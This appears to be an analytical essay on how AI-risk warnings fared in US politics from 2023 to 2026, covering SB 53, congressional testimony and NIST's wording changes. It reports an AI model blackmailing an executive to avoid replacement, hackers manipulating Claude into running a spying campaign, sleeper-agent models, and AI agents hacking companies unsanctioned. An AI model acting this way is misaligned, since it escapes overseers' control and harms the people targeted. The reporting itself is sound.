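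The argument soon turned to party politics. After a Bloomberg columnist wrote that Anthropic's principles had made it a White House target, Sacks denied targeting the company. He said the White House had recently approved Anthropic's Claude app for government use, and that the company had presented itself as "a foe of the Trump administration". He had some grounds for the second claim, since Amodei had once compared Trump to a "feudal warlord" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

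On 20 October Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He disclosed that his venture firm, Greylock, had invested in it. Sacks replied that Hoffman was the leading funder of "dirty tricks" against the president. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes another post, in which Sacks said the real issue was Anthropic's agenda to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states. Amodei published a long statement the next day.

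### Testing Sacks's argument

Regulatory capture happens when a company shapes regulation to serve its own interest, for example by burdening smaller rivals. Sacks's charge assumes that Anthropic is behind the state AI laws, that those laws hurt start-ups, and that Anthropic builds support for them by frightening people.

Anthropic did back state regulation. It was the only major AI lab to support SB 53, the California law that Governor Newsom had signed two weeks before Clark published his essay. It had also opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. But Sacks made a much bigger claim, that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a frenzy. a16z, whose partners opposed many of these laws, counted more than 1,000 state AI bills in a single year. In *AI #138 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a sharp critic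 of Sacks, could remember only one state bill that Anthropic had endorsed outright, SB 53, and thought the company would oppose most of the others if asked. Sacks's two-sentence post gave no evidence that Anthropic was involved in them.

Whether SB 53 burdens start-ups depends on which companies it covers. The law's text, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

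| Duty under SB 53 | Developer below 10^26 operations | Frontier developer, revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | No | No | Yes |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | No | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Basic facts and risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | No | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
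| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from models used internally | No | No | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
| Pay fines of up to $1 million per violation | No | No | Yes |

An ordinary start-up has no duties under this law. Neither does a company that adapts someone else's model, because a frontier developer must itself have used that much computing power. A company in the middle column would have low revenue but enough money to train a frontier model. It would have to publish a page of basic facts, report serious accidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

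In his reply, Amodei slightly overstated SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. Amodei (2025) said in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the revenue threshold meant the law applied only to the very largest AI companies. He later wrote that it did "not apply at all" to companies below $500 million. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, most provisions bind only large frontier developers, but some bind all frontier developers. The difference matters little to most start-ups, but it would matter to one training its first frontier model.

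According to Mowshowitz, Sacks had praised SB 53 a week earlier as a possible model for a national law. If so, it is hard to see how he could have counted it among the laws damaging start-ups.

Sacks had a stronger argument about the combined effect of many state laws. In December 2025 he complained of "50 different states running in 50 different directions" (Bloomberg, *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California*, 2025) and said that small companies would struggle to comply. A start-up with three lawyers has more trouble with fifty sets of rules than Google does, even if each set is reasonable. Anthropic partly agreed. Clark and Amodei both said they preferred a single federal standard and had supported SB 53 because Congress was slow.

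The third premise, about fear, has some support in Clark's own words. He said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", and that the best chance of a good outcome was to tell far more people what he and his colleagues were worried about. He plainly hoped that public concern would lead to regulation. But anyone who warns about a danger they want the government to address hopes for the same thing, and this doesn't show that Clark exaggerated the danger or wanted the regulation to hurt competitors.

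People who knew the field mostly thought Clark meant it. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that the people at Anthropic, a competitor, were obviously sincere. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, thought nobody would publish something that sounded so strange to ordinary readers unless they believed it. Albergotti (2025) reached the same view in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, after what he described as many years of weighing corporate nonsense. None of them could know what Clark believed, but a company inventing a scare to win over legislators would probably have chosen something easier to explain than a pile of clothes coming to life.

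### The best case for Sacks

Regulatory capture can happen even if Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe their warnings about the danger, because they could still prefer rules that happen to suit Anthropic. The company had published its safety plans before SB 53 passed, and according to the law's preamble, the major developers were doing this voluntarily. Complying would therefore take Anthropic little extra work, while a rival without such plans would have to write them. Anthropic also helped shape the law, since Amodei said that it had proposed an early version of the revenue exemption.

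404 Media, which had no sympathy for Sacks, observed that many of the AI industry's critics share his view that frightening warnings about AI make the companies building it seem more powerful and valuable, and that those companies then use their influence to get rules that favour them. The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira accepted that Anthropic's employees were worried, but thought the company gained from presenting safety as a solvable problem while it continued to build the technology.

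Amodei answered that hurting start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. This is only a partial answer, because Anthropic could want more start-ups that build products on Claude, such as legal research tools, and fewer that compete with it by training their own general-purpose models.

Sacks could also argue that SB 53 was only the beginning. According to the law's preamble, smaller companies' models may one day need legislation too, and from 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. Clark told Sacks that the law would produce "valuable evidence for future rules". a16z describes capture as a process in which companies need a regulator's approval to compete, and incumbents then shape the conditions for getting it. SB 53 created no such approval requirement, but Amodei called for one in June 2026.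 His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory testing of the most powerful models by qualified outsiders and a government power to block releases, modelled on aircraft regulation. A prediction in October 2025 that transparency rules would lead to a request for licensing would have been largely right.

In August 2026, after leaving his White House post, Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture on a podcast he co-hosts. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026), Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. Sacks then dismissed any regulatory agency for AI as "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval while China moved ahead. The testing Amodei had proposed in June would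 apply only above a threshold of computing power. Kahn accepted that large companies find it easier to comply with regulation, but noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

Sacks's October accusation still fails as he wrote it. SB 53 left ordinary start-ups alone, and Anthropic wasn't responsible for most of the state bills. The fair version of his argument is a prediction that regulation would grow and that a company with Anthropic's money and lawyers would cope with it better than most. That is a good reason to scrutinize Anthropic's proposals, but it is little evidence about whether Clark's fears were justified.

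### What changed in Anthropic's statements

Clark's tone changed quickly. In an essay on Monday, he had written that he was staring at something in the dark and was sure it was coming to life. In his reply to Sacks on X, he wrote about the value of a federal standard and about start-ups, which Anthropic had learned much about by selling to them. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and warned that a lack of sensible rules now could lead to the kind of overreaction that he thought had hurt the nuclear industry. He offered to work with Sacks and his team and didn't mention his fear, though he left the essay online. Mowshowitz, who had been at The Curve, said Clark and Anthropic had always talked about policy this way.

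Amodei's statement of 21 October went further. It opened by strongly agreeing with Vance that AI policy should maximise benefits such as medical breakthroughs and minimise harms. It then listed Anthropic's links with the administration:

- a two-year agreement with the Department of War worth $200 million, and Claude's use on classified networks
- an offer of Claude to the whole federal government for $1
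- public praise for Trump's AI Action Plan and support for his efforts to expand energy supply
- Amodei's "good conversation" with Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania
- attendance at White House events on healthcare and education, and former Trump officials on an advisory council

Amodei didn't give up the positions that had annoyed Sacks. He defended SB 53, repeated that the ten-year ban on state laws had been a mistake, and argued that selling advanced chips to China was a much greater threat to American leadership than one state law. He also devoted a section to showing that Claude wasn't politically biased, citing a study by the conservative Manhattan Institute. He said Anthropic would be honest about risks, but his statement didn't mention any catastrophic ones, such as losing control of AI, AI-assisted bioweapons or systems that improve themselves.

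Journalists disagreed about how much of a retreat this was. 404 Media said Amodei "directly grovels to Trump" and thought he was trying to calm investors. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) described the company as "staying true to the positions it has held all along" but under pressure to do damage control. Both descriptions fit Amodei's statement, which kept the company's policies but left out the fears behind them.

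The omission has an innocent explanation. Amodei was answering Sacks's charges that Anthropic was capturing regulators, harming start-ups, opposing the president and making "woke" AI, and a person accused of partisanship will naturally talk about the other party's ideas they like. But Sacks had also accused the company of fear-mongering, and Amodei could have explained in a paragraph why the fear was reasonable. He had plenty to lose by doing so. Axios listed government contracts and influence over policy among the things AI companies risk if they fall out with the administration.

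Amodei also wrote about the dangers of AI when he wasn't answering an accusation. In January 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic testified to Congress, he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words. He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of AI systems more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and asked what a national security adviser would worry about. He listed five dangers: the AI might act on hostile goals of its own, help terrorists cause mass destruction, help a dictator or a company seize power, put huge numbers of people out of work, or change society so fast that it became unstable.

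| | Clark's speech, October 2025 | Amodei's statement, October 2025 | Amodei's essay, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI acting against its makers' wishes | Central | Absent | Central, including possible human extinction |
| AI building better AI | Yes | Absent | Yes |
| Biological weapons | In passing | Absent | At length |
| Job losses | In passing | Absent | At length |
| Chip sales to China | Absent | Yes | Yes |
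| Tone towards the administration | Doesn't mention it | Stresses agreement | Critical of its policies |

Sacks's attack does not seem to have frightened Amodei away from the subject. His January essay is hardly more guarded than what he said before October, so the October statement looks like an exception. In the essay, he described ways in which an AI might decide to exterminate humanity, for example by concluding that it was playing a video game in which the goal was to defeat everyone else. He wrote that many American policymakers seemed to see nothing to worry about, and that "humanity needs to wake up". Fortune (2026) pointed out that much of this wasn't new, because Amodei had been warning about catastrophic risks, including AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons, for years.

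Amodei also reported that many people had told him Anthropic should stop publicly disagreeing with the government over regulation and chip exports, because the company might suffer for it. He answered that Anthropic's valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year it had been doing this. His account is evidence that people around the company expected punishment for speaking, which is one sign of a chilling effect. Amodei decided to speak anyway, but a founder whose company has just multiplied in value can ignore such advice much more easily than a junior researcher at a university or a small nonprofit that depends on a federal grant.

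### Amodei on the word "doomer"

Amodei disliked the label before Sacks's attack. On 30 July 2025 he told the Big Technology podcast, "I get very angry when people call me a doomer". Fortune (2025) reported that he was also denying an accusation that he wanted to control the AI industry, in a dispute with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Amodei explained that his father's death had made him impatient for what AI could do for medicine. According to The Decoder, his father died in 2006 of a disease for which researchers found a better treatment a few years later, raising the recovery rate from 50% to 95%.

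In his January essay, he nevertheless told readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. He said that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent, using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought this had made a backlash certain and turned the issue into a cultural fight. In his view, politicians had then swung from worrying about AI to promoting it, just as the real danger was getting closer.

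Some of this is a real disagreement about AI. Many pessimists argue that training a sufficiently capable system will almost inevitably teach it to seek power, because power helps with nearly any goal. Amodei thought this argument was plausible but did not prove its conclusion. He believed that AI systems are strange and unpredictable, and that some of their strange behaviour could become destructive, which made disaster a real possibility but not a likely one. He thought humanity's odds were good if it acted carefully.

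Amodei's use of the word "doomer" also protects him. By applying it to people on social media, he can discuss human extinction at length and still sound moderate. This is reasonable, since he does disagree with them. But it keeps the insult in use and makes things harder for researchers who are more pessimistic than he is and have thought about the subject just as carefully. Sacks wouldn't have accepted the distinction anyway. Clark, a co-founder of Amodei's company, had talked of creatures in the dark, which was closer to science fiction than anything in SB 53.

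Fear of Sacks is a poor explanation for Amodei's distancing himself from the "doomer" label, because he was already rejecting it in July, before the attack. He also wrote in a footnote to the January essay that its warning against prophecies of doom matched his warning against prophecies of salvation in an earlier essay about AI's benefits. A longer history of attacks on "doomers" may have taught him to avoid the word, but this subtler chill would be hard to distinguish from his sincere belief that the doomers are wrong.

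Amodei continued to reject the label and to issue warnings in 2026. In his June essay he said that he talked about job losses so that people could prepare, not because he wanted to be a "prophet of doom". In August the investor Gavin Baker blamed him for turning the public against AI and urged him to present it more positively. Amodei replied that people distrusted AI companies because the companies hadn't yet delivered the promised benefits, and that "a glitzy marketing campaign" wouldn't help.

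### The administration's change of mind in spring 2026

By the spring, some officials had begun to sound more like the people they had mocked. Anthropic had built a model called Mythos that was extremely good at finding ways to break into computer systems, and had given only about 50 companies access to a preview. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, by a columnist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, reported that the government came to see Mythos as a national security risk and that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access. It also reported that officials discussed an executive order to set up a working group on AI oversight, and that one option was a formal government review of new models before release.

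Trump had revoked President Biden's order on safety testing on the first day of his second term. Now Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models for review by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, which Paul Christiano had joined in 2024. By then Sacks had left his job as AI adviser for a seat on a presidential council on science and technology.

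At the same time, Anthropic was in a separate dispute over its refusal to amend its Pentagon contract to allow "all lawful use" of its models. The administration sought to designate the company a "supply chain risk" as a penalty for that refusal, not for anything its leaders had said about doom.

The shift made it easier to ask for regulation, at least on hacking. It probably did less to help people talk about extinction, since an official can worry about Chinese hackers using a model like Mythos without accepting any of the arguments about AI escaping human control. In June, Amodei welcomed Trump's executive order on AI as a small step in the right direction and used the opening to ask for binding tests, which he hadn't done in 2025. The tests would cover not only cyberattacks and biological weapons but also loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development.

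In the same essay he explained why he had previously asked for so little. Anthropic and many other safety advocates had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports. "These are not enough," he wrote, "but they have felt like all that was possible." Apart from politics, he said, nobody had known in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, and strict laws written too early might have required a lot of pointless paperwork.

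Amodei's first reason was, by his own account, strategic moderation, and it resembles Green-Lowe's reason for lobbying for audits when Green-Lowe would have preferred a worldwide moratorium. With SB 53 he was therefore asking for less than he thought the danger warranted, nearly the opposite of what Sacks had accused him of. It is less clear why he became bolder. Within a few months, Mythos gave him better evidence that AI was dangerous and made officials more willing to listen, so his June proposals would look much the same whether he was responding to the evidence or to the politics.

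## Testimony to Congress and federal research agreements, 2023 to 2026

Amodei's explanation was that Anthropic had asked for only as much as seemed possible. Congressional committees publish their witnesses' written statements, so readers can compare that explanation with what the company told Congress. Amodei testified to the Senate in July 2023, before the word "doomer" was in use in Washington. Clark testified to the House in June 2025, four months after Vice President Vance had mocked worries about AI safety. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified to the Senate in December 2025, seven weeks after Sacks had accused the company of fear-mongering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the Senate in May 2023 and again in May 2025.

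### Anthropic's witnesses

Amodei spent most of his 2023 statement to a Senate subcommittee, which was seeking principles for regulating AI, on the technology's dangers. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted them by how soon they might arrive. He said that bias and misinformation were already present, and that within two or three years AI might help far more people carry out a biological attack. In the longer term, systems that act on their own might become hard to control, and at the extreme a powerful AI could threaten "humanity as a whole", which he called existential risk.

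He told the senators that the long-term dangers might sound like science fiction but were "at least potentially real". He thought they were too abstract and distant to make good policy about, and suggested it might be best to start with nearer risks "that serve as practice for them". He mentioned signing the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, but left out the word "extinction" when he summarised it, saying only that these risks were a challenge humanity should not neglect.

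So Anthropic was talking to Congress about bioweapons rather than extinction more than two years before Sacks's post. Amodei explained in his testimony that this was based on his view of what makes workable policy. That reason fits strategic moderation better than fear.

His proposals were stronger than the language he used. He wanted to require new models to pass safety tests before release, and thought the tests could measure whether a system was able to escape human control. He warned that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and said this "may be a necessary outcome".

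In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), Clark told the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party that America could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning would not be enough unless it also got safety right. To illustrate "accident risks", in which an AI does something its makers never intended, he described an experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had the model work as an assistant at a fictional company and let it read emails implying that the company would soon replace the model and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair if the executive went ahead. Clark added that models from every major lab behaved similarly in tests, and that nobody had yet seen this behavior outside an extreme experiment.

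Clark chose to include this vivid example of an AI resisting human control, but he drew the reassuring conclusion that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". Less than four months later, he told the conference in Berkeley that he was deeply afraid.

Clark also asked for less than Amodei, who in 2023 had wanted the law to limit AI companies' control over whether to release their models. Clark wanted tighter limits on chip exports, more federal money for voluntary testing of AI models, and faster adoption of AI by government agencies. He told the committee that Anthropic already let NIST examine its models before release, under an agreement from August 2024, and that the company kept "full autonomy" over whether to release them.

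By December, danger from AI itself had almost disappeared from testimony. In *Statement for the Record*, Chhabra (2025) wrote 13 pages on chips, energy, factories and the ambitions of the Chinese Communist Party. He used "misaligned" and "misalignment" (the terms for AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) once each and mentioned dangerous biology once, all in a passage on the Chinese models that he wanted allied countries to distrust. He also described a spying campaign that Anthropic had disrupted in September 2025, in which hackers backed by the Chinese state had manipulated Claude into doing 80 to 90% of the tactical work without human help. He used the episode to argue that America needed better AI for defence, though a safety researcher might have used it to discuss how much an AI can now do unsupervised.

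In his statement, Chhabra urged the administration to resist pressure to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200. He compared relaxing the export controls to letting China into the World Trade Organization, which he regarded as a historic blunder. Sacks vocally supported relaxing the controls, as Platformer noted, so Chhabra's position is strong evidence against the idea that Sacks had frightened the company.

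Anthropic had another witness that month, Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. He appeared on 17 December at a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing (*The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2025). Graham (2025) said his subject was AI-enabled cyberattacks and the Chinese spying campaign.

In June 2026, the same committee's cybersecurity panel heard from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose six members include Anthropic and OpenAI. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) contains a transcript. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, said he hadn't come to advocate particular policies. He talked about hacking and foreign companies that copy American models by training on their outputs. The Republican chairman, Andy Ogles, had gone further in his opening remarks,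 warning that AI without safeguards could help someone through the hardest steps of building a biological weapon.

### Altman in 2023 and 2025

Altman changed his tone more than anyone at Anthropic did. In May 2023 he told senators that he most feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong "it can go quite wrong" (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI*). He also suggested that a new agency license the most capable models.

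Two years later, the Senate Commerce Committee invited Altman to a hearing on winning the AI race. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) wrote one short paragraph on safety and didn't ask for a licensing agency. He wrote that AI would create "new risk areas", that OpenAI therefore tested its models relentlessly, and that he believed the good would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". Most of the rest was about scientific discovery, cheaper AI and the data centres OpenAI wanted to build.

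Fortune (2025) described the senators as largely friendly and reported that Altman warned against letting ill-considered rules slow America down. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the hearing a notable shift in posture for some industry leaders, including Altman.

Fear of being called a doomer is a weak explanation for this shift in Altman's testimony. OpenAI had become a much larger business, with more than 500 million weekly ChatGPT users by its own figures, and Altman had stood beside President Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. He wanted chips, electricity and light regulation, which gave him a strong reason to sound cheerful. He may also have become less worried. It is unclear from his testimony which explanation is right. The comparison is also uneven, because his 2023 remarks were answers to questions and the later ones were a prepared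 text, and people tend to speak more loosely under questioning.

### What the word counts can support

The table shows how often each witness used certain words in the written statements from July 2023 and 2025. The counts include section headings and Clark's long addendum, but exclude footnotes, link URLs, and the names of hearings and committees.

| Word | Amodei, July 2023 | Altman, May 2025 | Clark, June 2025 | Chhabra, December 2025 |
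|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misaligned, misalignment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Biology, biological, biologist | 10 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Risk, risks (as nouns) | 35 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| China, Chinese | 0 | 0 | 12 | About 50 |

Anthropic's witnesses mentioned risk less over time and China more. Most of the decline in mentions of "risk" came between 2023 and June 2025, before Sacks posted his attack, so his post can't explain it. Trump's election, the new Congress, Vance's speech and the arrival of strong Chinese models in early 2025 all came during that period.

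The counts are poor evidence of fear. They fell from Clark to Chhabra after the attack, but the two men had different jobs and assignments. Chhabra works on national security and was speaking to a subcommittee on East Asia about "Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership", where talk of extinction would have been off topic. Congress's questions had also changed, from how to regulate AI when Amodei testified in 2023 to how to beat China when Clark, Chhabra and Altman testified in 2025.

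The change in Anthropic's requests is more informative, because the company chose its own recommendations. In 2023 it wanted mandatory tests that could slow the whole industry, and in 2025 it wanted voluntary ones. By June 2026 Amodei was asking for mandatory tests again. The requests weakened after a government hostile to regulation took office and strengthened after Mythos alarmed that government. This timing fits Amodei's own account. It would also fit Anthropic fearing punishment in 2025 and feeling safer in 2026, but Chhabra's attack on chip exports makes that harder to believe.

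Anthropic's and OpenAI's private statements to lawmakers might help show whether their public statements reflected strategy or fear, but committees don't publish transcripts of closed briefings. CyberScoop reported on one briefing that Graham helped to lead in 2026. According to a person who attended, members of both parties mostly cared about keeping America's lead in computing power, and they also asked whether the government was using Mythos. If that briefing was typical, Anthropic's public emphasis on chips was partly a response to lawmakers' interests.

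### From "hand-wringing" to new wording at NIST

Officials also changed their own language in this period. In February 2025 Vance told the AI summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, complained that international efforts to govern AI maintained "a general atmosphere of fear".

In March 2025, WIRED reported that NIST had sent a revised cooperative research agreement to the outside organisations working with the US AI Safety Institute. The revision removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills that NIST expected members to contribute, and asked members to give priority to reducing "ideological bias". One researcher who criticised the change asked WIRED not to name them, for fear of reprisal.

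In June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

The centre kept much of the institute's work and continued to sign voluntary testing agreements with companies. Clark told the House that same month that Anthropic was "heartened" by this. He asked Congress to fund the centre to test models for national security risks and for "further afield risks like the blackmail example". That phrase is a mild description of an AI threatening a person to avoid being switched off, though Clark had told the committee exactly what happened in the test.

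### How a condition differs from an insult

An insult such as "hand-wringing" harms researchers only if employers, funders or lawmakers hear it and think less of them, and researchers can't know beforehand whether that will happen. A condition attached to something they want, such as money, data or access to government experts, is in writing, so anyone can see whom it binds, what it covers and when it ends.

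For example, a university lab that studies whether AI models deceive their testers could carry on as before after Vance's speech, but its director might tone down the next interview in case a government funder is listening. The lab could still publish what it likes after NIST's revision. But if it wants to work with NIST, it has a reason to describe the project as research on "security" or "reliability", because safety research is no longer part of the agreement. The director may do this without any fear, just as applicants usually repeat the wording of the form they are filling in.

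American courts treat officials' insults differently from conditions on federal funding. An official who insults researchers is usually expressing the government's own opinion, which the government is free to do. A funding condition can be unlawful if it controls what recipients say outside the funded programme. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government bar clinics from advising patients about abortion within a family planning programme it funded. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a rule requiring groups that fought AIDS with federal money to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule dictated what the groups professed to believe in all their work.

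NIST's revision looks closer to the first case. The agency changed its description of the joint work it wanted, and left members free to write about AI safety elsewhere. It also had limited power over them, since federal laboratories don't pay their partners under this kind of agreement and a large company could leave. In the disclosure form for the December hearing, Graham declared no federal grants or contracts on the hearing's subject, so Anthropic had little money at stake in this area, although it did have a Pentagon contract. A small nonprofit whose reputation depended on working with the institute would have found it harder to leave.

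The health researchers in Kempner's study removed "red flag" words from their own applications, although the government had never told them to. NIST, by contrast, removed the words itself. If the consortium's papers later mention "safety" less often, that can't be counted as self-censorship without asking the people who wrote them. The anonymous researcher's account in WIRED is better evidence of a chill, because the researcher had a criticism, expected punishment for making it openly, and withheld their name. But this is one person, who feared the government's power over partners, a more concrete threat than being called a doomer.

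### Lawmakers who raised the fear themselves

While officials were taking "safety" out of documents, some members of Congress were talking about AI escaping human control. Clark's hearing in June 2025 was supposed to be about China, but according to the forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warning of a "rogue AI army" that had broken loose from its makers.

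Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, then asked Clark about the blackmail test and about "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something triggers hidden behaviour. Clark suggested that safety testing might reduce such risks. In Wildeford's account, Dunn answered, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better". Dunn had just invited Clark to talk about dangerous AI, so the subject of the hearing can't explain why Clark was so calm. Clark may have been sincere, since he did think AI could be made safe. Even so, the exchange resembles Soares's dinner, where a politician was also readier to worry than the expert expected.

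In April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics, described in an article reproduced by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel thought that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but wanted the government to pay for serious safety research. No other member raised a concern close to extinction. Min feared that the effects of AI on his constituents could cause a revolution, and others asked about fake pornography and leaks of government data.

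After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside systems, 19 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson in August to have the largest AI companies' chief executives testify, according to MLex's *AI CEOs should testify before Congress about security risks, House Democrats say* (2026). A letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) asked Amodei for details of three cases in which Anthropic's models had hacked companies without Anthropic knowing. Lawmakers could now ask about loss of control by investigating something that had happened, which takes much less nerve than predicting the end of humanity.

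In September, a researcher left Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) found that the reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings by lab employees. Ted Cruz, whom Soares had quoted as an opponent of regulation, talked on television about legislation to address AI's "catastrophic risks". Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican on the committee that heard Clark, said that Congress "cannot ignore the realities of AI". The official transcript of Clark's hearing, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), lists Moran as present. Moran and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, had also proposed that every AI system have a human-operated "kill switch".

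Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest. He planned a private briefing for senators of both parties with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who warns about its dangers (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). A week after the planned date, he presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet department for AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Congressional staff had responded with blank stares when Green-Lowe mentioned this kind of remedy a year or two earlier.

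Many members were not persuaded. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens who wanted urgent action, mostly Democrats, but he saw no sign that Republican leaders agreed. One senior Democrat on a committee told him that people who bring "extreme predictions" to Congress usually undermine their own credibility. This is rare direct evidence that advocates were right to fear losing credibility. The lawmaker would say this only anonymously, so by then it may have been risky to dismiss the danger in public too. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described OpenAI as the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks on a Senate bill. That same month, the company called for mandatory national safety requirements, a position much closer to Altman's in 2023 than to his 2025 testimony.

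In October Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). Within two weeks Anthropic was offering lawmakers a bill stronger than anything its witnesses had requested in 2025. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model if it found an imminent risk that the model would kill or injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. Senators could support the bill without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

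## Exit agreements and subpoenas as other causes of silence

NIST's revised agreement left its partners free to write about AI safety elsewhere. The exit agreements that OpenAI gave departing staff until May 2024 were much stricter, because they prohibited any criticism of the company for life.

### How the exit agreements worked

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that can become very valuable. Equity "vests" once someone has worked long enough to earn it, and people who leave normally keep what has vested. But according to Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who revealed OpenAI's exit papers, people leaving the company could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign, or if they signed and later criticised OpenAI. Piper, quoted in Futurism, thought the equity was probably worth millions of dollars. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it.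 *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) adds that the ban applied to criticism based on public facts.

Suppose a safety researcher with $1 million of vested equity left her company in early 2024 because she thought it was careless. If a journalist asked why she had left, she could lose the equity by answering honestly, or by saying she had signed an agreement that stopped her from answering. She would probably say she wanted a new challenge. A colleague who did want a new challenge would say the same, and so might one who was embarrassed to sound like a doomer.

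Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign the company's exit agreement and revealed his refusal on the forum LessWrong. He risked nearly $2 million by refusing, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry.

OpenAI backed down within days of the Vox story. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May the company told former staff it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its exit papers and to release former staff from existing ones, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised. Because people with mutual agreements might still be bound,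 an outsider couldn't assume that a quiet former employee was free to talk.

Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to equity and should have. Gizmodo reported that leaked documents with senior executives' signatures suggested he did know. In an April 2025 court declaration covered by Fortune (2025), former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused him of lying to employees about it. Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor.

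OpenAI's exit agreement restricted criticism of the company, whereas the "doomer" label is mostly used against people who predict catastrophe. This gives a rough way to tell their effects apart. A former employee who talks freely about human extinction but turns vague when asked about OpenAI is probably complying with the agreement. One who criticizes OpenAI's management but avoids the word "extinction" is more likely to be worried about being called a doomer.

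### The "right to warn" letter

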